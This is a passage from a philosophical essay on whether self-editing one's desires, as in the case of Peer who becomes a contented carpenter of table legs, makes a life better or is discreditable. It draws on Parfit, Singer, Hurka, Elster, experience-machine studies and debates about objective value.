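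In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood (2020) doubts that Parfit's addict is possible. The addict would have to want the injection strongly, know he was getting it and still want it while it happened, yet feel no pleasure. But Parfit thinks an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, Heathwood can't see how they differ from morning coffee, or from a food that a friend introduces you to and you come to crave. He suspects the word "addiction" distorts our judgement, because psychologists reserve it for habits that cause distress or harm.

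Experiments that separated wanting from liking in rats make it more plausible that an addict could crave something he doesn't like. Satisfying such a craving seems worthless. A desire theorist could accept this and count only desires for things that attract us, not for things we merely feel driven to get. Either way, the carpenter is more like the coffee drinker than the addict, because table legs attract him and he enjoys making them.

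Parfit also objects to summative theories because they can rank quantity above quality. He compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living and contains a few small pleasures a day. If we add up the satisfactions, the drab life comes out better once it is long enough. Heathwood defends this result in small steps. A life twice as long as the fifty superb years and 95 per cent as good at each moment seems better, and so does one twice as long again and slightly less good. After forty-five such steps, each day is worth about a tenth of a day in the original life, but the life lasts more than a quadrillion years. If each step is an improvement, the last life must be better than the first.

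Even if Heathwood is right, this doesn't strengthen the case for the carpenter's life, because Peer expects to live for ever with or without the edit. We have to compare the carpenter's satisfactions with those of an equally long life spent on something else.

### Desires as debts

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a more radical response, which he calls antifrustrationism: having a desire and satisfying it is never better than not having the desire. He imagines that we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman a pill that makes her want it to be red. Her new desire is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that we have done her a favour.

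Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, presents a similar view as a moral ledger, in which creating a desire enters a debit and satisfying it cancels that debit. Singer points out that we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. On this view, each of the 162,329 legs in Peer's warehouse has cancelled one debit, and reaching his target of two hundred thousand would only bring him back to zero.

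If this is right, the satisfactions created by the edit can't make up for any loss. But neither can the satisfaction Peer gets from writing operas, since he also had to acquire that desire. It would also mean that someone who learns to love coffee gains nothing on the mornings when she gets it, and is worse off on the mornings when the café is closed.

Singer avoids this conclusion about coffee by allowing that a new desire can be a means to something we already want. People take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, because they want the pleasure of eating when hungry. So whether a desire is worth acquiring depends on whether the whole experience is desirable given our other long-standing preferences. Learning to like coffee usually passes this test, but so does Peer's carpentry, because he has long wanted pursuits that will absorb him.

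Singer also raises a serious objection to his own model. Everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so even the best life anyone can realistically hope for ends with a small debit. If the model were right, it would have been better if none of us had been born.

McMahan (2025), in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally "Replaceable"?*, argues that the debit model has an even worse problem. We begin life with no desires, so if acquiring and satisfying them only ever brings us back to zero, getting what we want can't make our lives positively good. McMahan thinks the model works for thirst because thirst is usually a conditional desire in Williams's sense, but that acquiring and satisfying categorical desires must be able to benefit us. He also quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that lacking some of the things we want is an indispensable part of happiness.

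The carpenter does well on this account, since his desire to make table legs gives him a reason to live. But McMahan adds that new desires improve a person's life only if he remains closely connected psychologically to who he was before. The carpenter keeps his memories but has stopped caring about nearly everything that used to matter to him, so it isn't clear whether he meets this condition.

According to McMahan, Singer dealt with the problem about being born by accepting that some things, such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge, have value apart from anyone's preferences. But if pleasure can make up for the debits in an ordinary life, the carpenter's pleasure counts in his favour too, and we still have to weigh it against what he has given up.

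### Approving of one's desires

Parfit rejects the proposal that we ignore only desires that the person would rather not have. This would deal with the drug, since the addict wishes he didn't crave it. But a man in agony wants very strongly not to be in that state, and he too would prefer not to have his desire, because he wouldn't have it if he weren't in pain. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that agony isn't bad for him.

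It may help to ask instead which desires he would endorse on reflection. A man in agony can endorse his desire for the agony to stop, even though he wishes he had no reason to want this. Most coffee drinkers would also endorse their taste for coffee. But Heathwood mentions people with a severe religious upbringing who enjoy some innocent pleasure and wish they didn't. If we counted only the desires such people endorse, we might have to ignore the pleasure and count their aversion to it, though most of us would say they would be better off without the aversion.

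The carpenter endorses his desire to make table legs, and if he ever had doubts, the exoself could remove them. We could instead ask Peer to reflect before the edit. As things stand, he would approve of it. But if Kate persuaded him to think harder, he might decide against it. The carpenter might reflect just as carefully after the edit and reach the opposite conclusion, so we would still have to decide whose reflection counts.

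### Desires made to be satisfied

Discounting desires that someone created because they would be easy to satisfy gives strange results for ordinary tastes, although people are rightly suspicious of anyone who decides to want only what is available. Suppose two neighbours love skiing equally. One was taken skiing as a child, while the other moved to the area as an adult and decided to learn because the snow was there. It would be odd to say that the same afternoon on the slopes benefits only the first.

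It would also be odd to ignore a desire forever because of how it began. Suppose someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may not have benefited her, but once she wants the book, a friend who gives it to her does seem to benefit her. The man who got the carpenter's passion from a blow to the head didn't create his desires in order to satisfy them, so this rule would count his satisfactions in full and the carpenter's not at all, even if they led identical lives. The two men seem to differ in what they did, which premise 5 addresses, and not in how good their days are.

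A narrower rule applies only to the decision to create a desire. Under this rule, the hypnotist can't justify creating the woman's desire by pointing out that she will enjoy getting the book. But once the desire exists, or is going to exist anyway, everyone has reason to satisfy it. Likewise, Peer can't cite the carpenter's future satisfactions as a reason for the edit, though Kate has some reason to leave the carpenter alone once he is at work. But the rule also means we can't count a friend's future enjoyment as a reason to teach her chess. And it leaves open whether the edit makes Peer better off. If it does, we need to know why he should ignore that when he decides.

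Each of these repairs either fails to exclude the carpenter's satisfactions or also excludes some that we value in ordinary lives. Someone who accepts premise 4 would do better to grant that the carpenter's satisfactions count, and argue that he loses more than he gains. Premise 4 would then depend heavily on premise 3, because he loses something only if a life absorbed in table legs is worse than one spent on opera.

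### Two selves and four scores

Peer and the carpenter may also disagree about which life is better. Heathwood describes a similar choice, in which a billionaire offers you a "Brand-New Life". You would move to a city that doesn't appeal to you, take up a career that doesn't interest you, and never see your friends or family again. A "complacency pill" would gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life. You would end up getting far more of what you want than if you refused.

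Suppose Peer is considering becoming the permanent carpenter but is less keen on the idea than he is in the novel. Each self scores both lives out of 100.

| Scored by | Life without the edit | Life with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Peer before the edit | 70 | 20 |
| The carpenter after the edit | 10 | 90 |

One way to compare the lives is by the desires Peer actually has. If he refuses the edit, he keeps his present desires, by which the unedited life scores 70 and the edited life 20, so the edited life would have been worse for him. If he accepts, he acquires the carpenter's desires, by which the edited life scores 90 and the unedited life 10, so the edited life is better for him. Heathwood finds this bizarre and perhaps incoherent.

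Heathwood agrees with Parfit that we should judge each life by the desires the person would have while living it. We then compare 70 with 90, so the edit is better. He accepts that the Brand-New Life would also be better for him, but he says he wouldn't choose it and doesn't think refusing would be irrational. He can say both because, like Parfit, he thinks choosing what is worse for oneself isn't always irrational. He leaves open what makes the refusal rational, which is what Peer would most need to know.

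The philosopher Krister Bykvist reaches a similar view about which scores matter in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). He imagines someone who will wish he were single if he marries, and wish he were married if he doesn't. Bykvist argues that whether you should lead a life doesn't depend on how you would feel about it if you never led it. This rules out Peer's 20 in the table, because that is the score he would give the carpenter's life if he never lived it. It rules out the carpenter's 10 for the same reason, which leaves 70 against 90.

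But the carpenter's life includes the time before the edit, when Peer dreaded it. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), compares a person at different times to a group of people making a joint decision. He proposes scoring each option by a weighted average of the values of the past, present and future selves it involves. Without the edit, Peer's values stay the same and the average is 70. With the edit, his earlier self's score is 20 and his later self's is 90. If the two selves have equal weight, the average is 55, so he should refuse. He should accept only if his earlier self has less than two-sevenths of the weight.

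The answer therefore depends on how much weight each self gets. If a self's weight depends on how long it lasts, an immortal carpenter will eventually outweigh Peer's earlier objections almost completely. If Peer gives more weight to selves who resemble him now, as Pettigrew thinks there is some reason to do, the carpenter will count for less.

The figures are also comparable only if the two selves use the same scale. Multiplying both of the carpenter's scores by ten wouldn't change his preferences, but it would give the edited life 900 points, and his preference would win even if Peer's earlier self had 90 per cent of the weight. The same problem arises with two friends who have different tastes, but neither friend can choose how strongly the other will feel, whereas Peer can choose how strongly his later self will feel. If stronger feelings earn higher scores, he can make almost any life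 win by telling the exoself to make him care about it enough.

### "I will be glad afterwards"

Being glad of a choice doesn't show that it was the better one, so Peer couldn't dismiss this arithmetic by saying that he will be glad he made the edit. Parfit gives the example of staying at home to read *King Lear* and never regretting it. If he had gone to a party instead, he might never have regretted that either. If being glad of a choice showed that it was the better one, each evening would have been better than the other.

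Parfit's solution is to compare how strong the feelings would be. If he would be very glad to have read *King Lear* and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, then reading gave him the better evening. This comparison is sensible for someone who can't adjust how glad he feels, but Peer can set his gladness to whatever level he likes.

Being glad of a change afterwards can still be good evidence for it in ordinary cases. When a former smoker says that you'll be glad you gave up, she has tried both lives and has no special reason to be glad regardless of how quitting turned out. The carpenter has tried both lives too, but the exoself would have made him equally glad if it had set him to sorting bottle caps, so we can infer from his gladness that the edit worked, but very little about whether it was worth making.

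### The pill that changes what one loves

Peer has arranged his life so that he has little to lose, apart from Kate. The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a choice for someone with more to lose. In his example, he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would immediately replace all his desires with desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He is certain that taking it would give him greater well-being over his lifetime.

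Some of our reluctance may come from how dreary the new pursuits sound. But if the pill instead gave him a passion for science, and he spent his days happily reading about it, many people would still refuse the pill. A defender of premise 2 can't say that science is too trivial to deserve his interest. The problem seems to be that he would stop loving Sam, and no amount of enjoyment from reading about science could replace that for him now.

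John Rawls thought that theories which favour such changes treat us as "bare persons", ready to give up our attachments and loyalties whenever another life promises more satisfaction. One response is that we benefit people by satisfying the desires they already have, and that satisfying new desires can't make up for frustrating those. On this view, giving Arneson's man the pill against his will would be worse for him, however happy it made him. But the view has trouble with someone who doesn't yet want much. It seems good for a bored teenager to come to love music, friends and work, even if he has little desire for them now. A compromise is to let new satisfactions outweigh old attachments only when the gain is large. Anyone who accepts this has to say how large, and the exoself can supply very large gains.

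Arneson suggests that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. That is hard to accept if we imagine being Sam, but in that case we may be sad for Sam rather than for the friend. Similarly, Kate could have good reason to grieve if Peer deleted his interest in her, even if he was no worse off.

If Peer let the exoself remove his interest in Kate so that he could become the permanent carpenter, the edit would be much like Arneson's pill. But this objection, like the complaint that he neglects her, isn't specific to making table legs.

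### An argument about deleting boredom

*Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers a civilisation with nearly perfect control over its environment. The post accepts that boredom has been useful, partly because it drives scientific progress. But it suggests that once boredom harms people more than further progress helps them, they could delete boredom or choose when to feel it.

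In the comments, one reader replied that mathematics contains infinitely many problems, and that music and poetry are probably as rich. The post's author wondered whether these discoveries would be any more exciting than finding another digit of pi, and asked whether the reader would accept a way to feel the same thrill directly if the exciting truths ran out. The reader said he would prefer death. He regarded living in a steady state, or in a cycle of repeating states, as morally equivalent to dying.

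Another forum member answered with a small model. An agent estimates how many different future states it could reach and acts to increase that number. It feels pleasure when the number goes up and pain when it goes down. Its reward at each step is the change in the number plus a constant, *c*, which sets how it feels when nothing changes. Suppose the number rises from 100 to 110 and then stays there. If *c* is zero, the agent gets a reward of 10 and then nothing. If *c* is 5, it gets 15 and then 5 at every later step. If *c* is −5, it gets 5 and then loses 5 at every step until the number rises again.

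On this model, humans have a negative *c*, which causes the discomfort we call boredom. The discomfort can be useful because it can push an agent off a low peak, where every small change makes things worse even though a higher peak exists further away. Some search programs deal with this problem by deliberately making a few bad moves. Deleting boredom amounts to raising *c*, which makes the agent feel better but leaves its number at 110. On this model, then, the edit would improve people's feelings but not their well-being.

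The conclusion follows only if the number measures well-being, which the model assumes without argument. Its author admits that the human setting of *c* comes from evolution, which doesn't show that we ought to keep it. He adds that we shouldn't remove boredom until we understand what it does, and that contented people might stop growing. *Utopic Nightmares* accepts the need for caution but asks why growth would still matter if each further step brought only a tiny benefit, while a higher *c* would bring a large one at every step.

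The two sides agree about what deleting boredom would do, but they value the result differently. One adds up the agent's rewards, so it counts the carpenter's manufactured contentment in full. The other considers only the range of futures the agent can reach, so it gives that contentment no weight. Both positions are hard to hold consistently. If only rewards matter, the agent has no reason to stop at deleting boredom, since it could raise *c* without limit and never do anything again. The other view implies that an agent is doing very well if it can reach a vast range of futures, even if it would be miserable in all of them.

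## What would make the change discreditable, and which ordinary changes are not

Premise 5, that making the edit deliberately is discreditable, could be true even if the carpenter's life went very well. But people change their own tastes all the time, and we mostly admire them for it. Someone who trains herself to enjoy running in the rain has also edited an attitude, though slowly and without an exoself. If Peer has done something worse, his edit must have a fault that hers lacks. He may care too much about a trifle, have adjusted his wants to what was easy to get, or have silenced a complaint he should have dealt with.

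### Caring too much about too little

Thomas Hurka's *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) starts from goods such as pleasure, knowledge and achievement, and treats virtue as having the right attitudes to them. He holds that it is good to love what is good and hate what is evil. In *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, Hurka calls this a "higher-level" account because it defines virtue by its relation to a more basic moral concept.

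Hurka also thinks we should love things in proportion to their value. If one thing is *n* times as good as another, we should love it *n* times as intensely, and any other ratio is bad in itself. Pettigrove (2022) quotes this rule in *What Virtue Adds to Value* in order to attack it. Suppose that a friendship is ten times as good as a well-turned table leg. By Hurka's rule, a man should then love his friend ten times as intensely as he loves table legs. The carpenter instead loves table legs ten times as intensely as his friend.

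This makes Peer's fault similar to selfishness. A selfish man is right to care about his own comfort, but he cares about it more than about other people's much greater needs. Hurka separates such vices of disproportion from malice, which is a love of evil, and from callousness, which is indifference to it. So the charge against Peer is fairly mild, since nobody accuses him of loving anything bad.

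The rule also leaves him a way out, because it covers only ratios. The exoself could leave his passion for table legs at 10 and raise his love for Kate to 100, and he would then presumably put down his chisel and go to see her.

The man whose passion came from a blow to the head has attitudes that are just as disproportionate, so Hurka needs a further step to criticise the act of editing. He counts a well-proportioned attitude as a good in itself, so anyone who cares about goods should also care about keeping their attitudes in proportion. Peer deliberately gave up that proportion for a few enjoyable decades, which the injured man did not do.

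Hardly anyone meets Hurka's standard, and Pettigrove doubts that we should want them to. A ten-year-old reasons and converses better than her four-year-old brother, but we would think less of a mother who loved her more for it. Pettigrove makes the same point about ambition by imagining Joan, who becomes fascinated by King Arthur as a student, writes a doctoral thesis on a neglected text and spends thirty years on medieval Welsh literature. She could have worked on worthier things. But people usually take up projects because of their abilities, their opportunities and what happens to interest them, and Pettigrove sees nothing improper in saying that a subject is fascinating but doesn't matter very much.

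One could defend Joan by arguing that her enthusiasm lets her achieve more in a lesser field than she would have in a greater one. Pettigrove replies that this is only sometimes true, and that it is the wrong kind of reason for valuing the subject anyway. Burgess, in *Virtues and Values, Without Disproportion or Dysfunction*, finds Pettigrove's case against proportionality persuasive and adds that the proportionality principle presupposes a single kind of value. If friendships and table legs are good in different ways, there may be no number *n* to put into Hurka's rule.

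Pettigrove seems right about Joan, but Joan isn't much like the carpenter. Her fascination left her room to teach hundreds of students, celebrate their successes and feel sad when things went badly for them. A weaker rule would require people to stay responsive to the great goods within their reach, but not to rank their loves by worth. That rule would excuse Joan and still count against the carpenter. Peer may have had something like it in mind when he told the exoself to leave his interest in Kate alone.

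### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fox to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that have been reduced to match what a person can get. The fox's preference changes without his choosing or noticing it, because wanting what one can't have is uncomfortable. Elster thinks this makes the preference less the fox's own, and he objects to utilitarians who would conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes.

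Elster treats deliberate change differently. Stoics and Buddhists recommend that people shape their own desires, which he calls character planning. This can also leave a person wanting only what he has, but the planner knows what he is doing. He also tends to raise his opinion of what he can get, rather than lower his opinion of what he can't, as the fox does. For example, a planner who can get only blackberries might learn to love them and still admit that grapes are delicious.

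Peer therefore seems to escape the charge. He instructed the exoself knowingly and describes the arrangement openly to Kate. He could have had the opera house or the mathematics library as easily as the lathe, so his love of table legs can't be an adjustment to scarcity. One could object that a planner decides what he wants to become, whereas Peer left that to chance, and Kate comes close to this complaint when she asks him to choose more carefully. But it accuses him of carelessness, which is a different fault from the fox's.

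The carpenter would resemble the fox in the fable of the sour grapes if the exoself had also persuaded him that opera was worthless. It could just as easily have removed his desire for opera without changing his opinion of it.

### Silencing a complaint

A runner with a stress fracture takes painkillers so that she can keep training. Unlike the fox, she knows exactly what she is doing, and her love of running need not be disproportionate. Her fault is evasion, because the pain was a sign of a real problem that she could have dealt with by resting, and she got rid of the pain instead.

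All three conditions matter. If nothing is wrong with her foot, she has only stopped a pain. If the bone will never heal, nobody would tell her to put up with the pain. If she breaks her foot on a mountain and takes the pills to get down to a hospital, they help her deal with the injury.

Of the three faults, evasion fits boredom best, because boredom is often a sign that something is wrong. But that sign is sometimes mistaken, and then getting rid of the boredom isn't evasive.

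Peer wasn't bored with table legs before the exoself sent him to the lathe, since he hadn't been making any. He feared the boredom of living for ever, and he can't remove its cause without giving up the endless life. He is more evasive about the beetles, because he covers his unease about them with invented memories and never finds out whether it was justified. He may also be evading something about Kate, if only the lathe keeps him from missing her.

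### Seven cases

The table applies the three charges to some changes that people make, or might make, to themselves.

| Case | Out of proportion? | Sour grapes? | Evasion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking an antidepressant | Usually the reverse | No | Only if she could remove the cause and won't |
| Learning to enjoy vegetables or opera | No | No | No |
| A monk content with breathing | Only if he has stopped caring about people | No | Only if he is running away from something |
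| A prisoner who learns to love her cell | Yes | Yes, unless she planned it | Not while the door is locked |
| A factory worker who makes a game of the line | No | No | Perhaps |
| A utopian with nothing useful left to do | Depends on what he neglects | No | No |
| Peer | Yes | No | In part |

Learning to enjoy opera is easy to defend, because it brings someone closer to loving opera as much as it deserves. A man who trains himself to like sprouts for his health does so for the wrong kind of reason, since their health benefits have nothing to do with whether they are delicious. Yet nobody thinks worse of him, so Peer's edit can't be discreditable merely because he made it for its benefits.

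Depression often deadens people's interest in food, friends and work, so a drug that restores it makes their attitudes more proportionate. The charge of evasion is harder to dismiss, because taking the same drug can be evasive for one person and not for another. Suppose a woman is miserable because her employer bullies her, and a pill makes the bullying bearable. If she takes it to avoid confronting him or leaving, she resembles the runner in training. But she may have been too low to look for another job without it, in which case she resembles the runner on the mountain.

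The monk is content with breathing, not fascinated by it. He need only believe that he can attend to his breath without wanting anything else, not that breath is a great good. If a novice's grief still moves him, he has kept his sense of proportion. If he left two small children to find this calm, people would blame him for leaving them, just as much as if he had left to study the violin.

The three charges are easiest to tell apart in the prisoner's case. Elster's charge applies to her, as it does to the fox, if her love for the cell grew without her noticing, but not if she set out to love it, perhaps by studying how the light moves across the wall. She may still love the cell more than it deserves, but most people would call that strength of mind, which suggests that an attitude can be out of proportion without discrediting anyone. She also isn't evading anything, because she can't leave.

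Suppose the governor then unlocks the cell. Elster suggests that preferences formed through resignation tend to reverse when the lost options return, while those formed through experience tend to last. If the prisoner walks out at once, she was probably only resigned to staying. The exoself would spoil this test, since it can make any preference last. It could also make a prisoner stay in an open cell for ever, which would give us some reason to regret even a sensible edit.

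Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's *Flow* (1990) describes a factory worker, Rico Medellin, who did the same operation almost six hundred times a day and was supposed to take forty-three seconds each time. He treated it as an athletic event, and after five years his best daily average was twenty-eight seconds. He was also taking evening courses in electronics to move to more complex work, so he wasn't using the game to avoid the problem of a dull job. It would be more worrying if the game kept everyone on the line from asking for breaks. The employer would then profit from the workers' contentment, and might be more to blame than they were.

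The utopian has no useful work to return to and nobody who needs him. The weaker rule of proportion counts against him if he deletes his interest in friendship and music while both are still available. If he has exhausted them, there is nothing he ought to love more than whatever he chooses.

### Reasons, worth, reversibility and loss

The case of the woman with the bullying employer shows that an agent's reason can matter, since the drug is the same whether or not she takes it to avoid acting. Peer's reason is to have something absorbing to do in an endless life. This is hardly shameful, and retired people take up gardening for much the same reason.

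The worth of the object matters less than one might expect. Peer's instruction to change his interests at random gave him table legs, but it also gave him comic operas and group theory. If giving that instruction was discreditable, it was still discreditable when it made him a mathematician. Kate can fairly criticize him for being willing to accept any interest, but not also for happening to get a trivial one. The permanent carpenter is different because he switched off the random changes knowing that he would be left with table legs.

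Being able to undo a change is little protection if the change removes any wish to undo it. If the carpenter had a switch that restored his old tastes, he would never use it. Peer's random timer is a better safeguard because it works whether or not he wants it to. Someone who learns to love opera needs no safeguard, because her other judgements stay as they were and she can stop going.

In most of these cases, whether the change is discreditable seems to depend on what the agent gives up. Someone who comes to enjoy vegetables gives up nothing. The prisoner had already lost her freedom when she began to love the cell. The permanent carpenter gave up his interest in nearly everything else, though all of it was available to him and he was good at some of it. This supports a narrow version of premise 5, on which it is discreditable to destroy one's care for great goods within reach merely to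 avoid the trouble of pursuing them. Peer, who changes course every few decades, does fairly well by this standard, except in his treatment of Kate.

### Is it only snobbery?

When nothing better is available to engage with, removing boredom seems as innocent as taking an anaesthetic. Someone who switched it off for nine hours in an airport, or for a month in an isolation ward, would harm nobody and miss out on nothing. Looking down on her for it would only show a preference for people to suffer with dignity.

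Contempt for the lathe may not be much better founded. Kate compares Peer to a factory robot, and some of the insult depends on the low status of factory work. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, European princes took up lathe-turning as an accomplishment, and Peter the Great kept a turning workshop in his Summer Palace. People at those courts would not have considered it a contemptible hobby. Similarly, people who laugh at trainspotters tend to respect Joan, though she and the trainspotters may all spend decades on details that few others care about.

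Snobbery can't be the whole explanation, because many people would object to the permanent carpenter even if he carved ivory for an emperor, on the grounds that he had given up everything else. But anyone who feels contempt for Peer should check whether they would still feel it if he made something more prestigious.

### Machines, pills and the life one already has

A reluctance to change one's life could also distort the judgement, and experiments on Robert Nozick's experience machine give some idea of how much. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality.

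Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked American undergraduates, 24 in each group, to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of the 24 chose it. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that half the students still preferred the machine when their real life was that of a millionaire in Monaco, so the unpleasantness of prison may not be the whole explanation. De Brigard attributed the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they already are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds aversion to risk as another possible influence.

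Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half far more. About 55 per cent of the 77 students thought Boris should choose the machine, roughly 40 percentage points more than chose Nozick's machine for themselves. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes only 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing irrelevant factors. The status quo figure is itself uncertain. In an earlier run, 75 of 124 students favoured the machine when Boris had already divided his life between machine and reality, against 45 of 93 when he hadn't, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

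Some of the apparent bias may also be loyalty. Basil Smith pointed out that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by unplugging. Weijers later asked 140 American adults about a machine for one person, and 42 per cent said they should accept a place. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, and 68 per cent of that group said they should accept. If people refuse largely because of whom they would leave behind, their reason would apply to Peer's neglect of Kate but not to his love of wood.

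Rowland objects that Boris's life in the machine was much more enjoyable, so people could choose it for him and still value reality. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

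Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with less invasive offers, including an "experience pill" that makes nearly all of a person's experiences pleasant without harming her health. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent would enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take the experience pill. It argues that the pill is a poor test of Nozick's question, because someone who takes it still perceives the real world. She gives up only feelings that suit her situation. That makes the pill a better test of Peer's case than the machine, since he is under no illusion either. The pill doesn't give anyone a passion for table legs, but a slight majority would accept pleasure that their circumstances might not merit.

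These studies asked what to choose, or what would be best for Boris, but not whether people would think less of someone who accepted. Some students still gave a moral reason for refusing the machine. They said they had responsibilities to others, which Nozick had told them to ignore. Similarly, a person's horror at the thought of becoming the carpenter may combine fear of losing her present life, worry about the people in it and a judgement about his character. Only the judgement about his character bears on premise 5.

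In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for status quo bias. People who think it would be bad to have less of something are asked whether they would like more of it and, if not, why the present amount is best. Few people would choose to be bored more easily than they are. They can answer that less boredom would leave them stuck in bad jobs and more would stop them finishing anything. This is a good reason for most of us to leave our boredom roughly where it is. The reason is weaker for Peer, because his exoself moves him on to something else anyway, but it applies to the permanent carpenter.

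## What "objectively" could mean here

Peer tells Kate that her discontent is as arbitrary as his contentment. Premise 6 is that the faults in the permanent carpenter's life are objectively bad. Whether Peer's claim damages that premise depends on what "objectively" means, and it could mean any of four things.

1. It is bad whatever the agent concerned thinks or feels about it.
2. It is bad whatever any human being thinks or feels about it.
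3. It is bad whatever any possible valuer, human or not, thinks or feels about it.
4. Its badness gives every agent a reason to act, for instance by avoiding it.

A claim can be objective in one of these senses but not in another. A man who spells "accommodate" with one *m* is wrong whatever he thinks, even though English spelling depends entirely on what English speakers accept. A philosopher could hold that the carpenter's life is bad whatever anyone feels, and still deny that this gives a being who cares only about table legs any reason to change it. Conversely, Christine Korsgaard and other followers of Kant argue that some reasons bind every agent because of what anyone must value in order to act, without accepting that anything has value independently of valuers.

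None of the four claims implies that feelings are irrelevant to how good a life is. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) makes this point about Hitler. Street explains that everyone agrees he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. The dispute is over whether anyone's opinion of his depravity helps make it true. Similarly, the carpenter must be fascinated for his fascination to be misplaced, but it may be misplaced whether or not he agrees.

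Most of the argument depends only on the claim about the agent concerned. Premises 1 and 2 require that the carpenter can be wrong about table legs, and that changing his rewards can't make him right. Premises 3 and 4 require that his approval of his life doesn't make up for what is missing from it. Premise 5 requires only what we assume about a bully who is proud of himself.

A critic would need a stronger sense of "objectively" to say that the carpenter's life would be bad even if every human lived the same way. Kate would need one too if she hopes to argue him out of that life, because he would need a reason to listen.

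### Realism and the expert carpenter

Realists about value, in Street's sense, hold that some evaluative truths don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes. If some of those truths are about what merits interest, table legs would merit little even if every mind adored them, and the carpenter is mistaken to find them so interesting.

But someone can be a realist about other values without being a realist about interest. Thomas Nagel, who defends realism about much else, thinks that most of what we pursue is optional. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* quotes him as saying that such things "acquire value only because of the interest we develop in them". If table legs belong in this group, the carpenter's interest is enough to make them valuable.

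*Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* rejects Nagel's exception. It argues that even a favourite ice cream is good in itself, and that people differ in which good things they can appreciate. It compares this ability to ordinary expertise. In a professor's study, a janitor notices a banana skin in the wrong bin while a botanist notices a rare orchid from Borneo, and both things are really there. Likewise, someone who comes to love Rothko's paintings may feel that she has discovered a depth they always had, rather than that her preferences have merely changed.

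Peer could say that the exoself has given him an eye for wood. Kate can't object that it did so by accident, because on this account people often owe their expertise to accidents, such as acute hearing or a childhood full of music. But an expert has to perceive something that is really there, so a student who sees tiny pink elephants among the orchids isn't an expert on them. Kate could therefore admit that the grain is beautiful and that Peer sees it better than she does, but deny that it merits an eternity of attention. As a carpenter, Peer has also lost his ear for opera, which this kind of realist would count as a loss whatever he has gained.

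### A sensibility that can improve

John McDowell, in *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), and David Wiggins, in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), look for a position between realism of this sort and the view that wanting something makes it valuable. McDowell compares values to colours. We can't explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look to creatures like us, but a tomato is still red in the dark, and a person who calls it green is wrong. He adds that, unlike a red object, which simply causes a certain experience, a valuable object merits a certain response.

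Wiggins thinks properties and responses develop together. People begin by laughing at some things, then argue about which of them deserved it, and in the process both their sense of humour and their idea of what is funny become more refined. Nobody can define the funny without mentioning amusement, but people can still be wrong about whether a joke is funny.

On this view, the carpenter is mistaken if the exoself has damaged his sensibility, but he may be right if the exoself has improved it. People usually improve their taste by noticing more and making comparisons, and they can then help others notice things those others had missed. Peer does some of this when he talks to Kate about the wood. But although he has both written operas and turned table legs, he prefers the lathe because the exoself changed his preference, not because he compared the two.

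The verdict is harder to defend if everyone makes the same edit. Suppose all the Copies gave themselves a passion for table legs and argued about them for ten thousand years, with rival schools and learned critics. Their taste would be very refined by their own standards. If being interesting means meriting the interest of a community with developed taste, table legs would be interesting.

The same problem arises for colour. If a drug in the water made grass look to everyone the way tomatoes look now, we could say that grass had turned red, or we could say that it was still green because "red" refers to how things look to people as they are today. Anyone who wants to keep criticising the Copies needs the second kind of answer, which ties the standard permanently to one sensibility.

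### Fixing the standard

Yudkowsky gives that kind of answer for morality in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). He says we can treat the word "sexy" as a function with two inputs, an admirer and a person admired, so that the result depends on who is looking. Or we can treat it as a function of only the person admired, with one particular sense of attractiveness built in. He thinks "right" works in the second way. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them still wouldn't be right, because by "right" he doesn't mean whatever his future self wants.

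We can do the same for boredom. Let B(*x*, *m*) be how boring *x* is by the standards of a mind *m*. The exoself changes Peer's mind, so B(table legs, Peer) falls from a high number to zero. But if "boring" means B(*x*, *h*), where *h* is the human standard, then editing Peer doesn't change how boring table legs are, because Peer isn't one of the inputs.

Yudkowsky doesn't think this standard exists in nature apart from minds. He imagines a mind that automatically sees any group of objects in terms of the remainder when their number is divided by five. It would see 17 objects as having a remainder of 2. Anyone who says the remainder is 3 is wrong, even though the remainder isn't an extra physical ingredient of the objects.

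In Yudkowsky's account, the human standard also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, not just what people like now. That is how he can say that people who accepted slavery were mistaken. But this standard makes the verdict on Peer less secure than it looks, because there might be a good argument for the exoself that we haven't heard.

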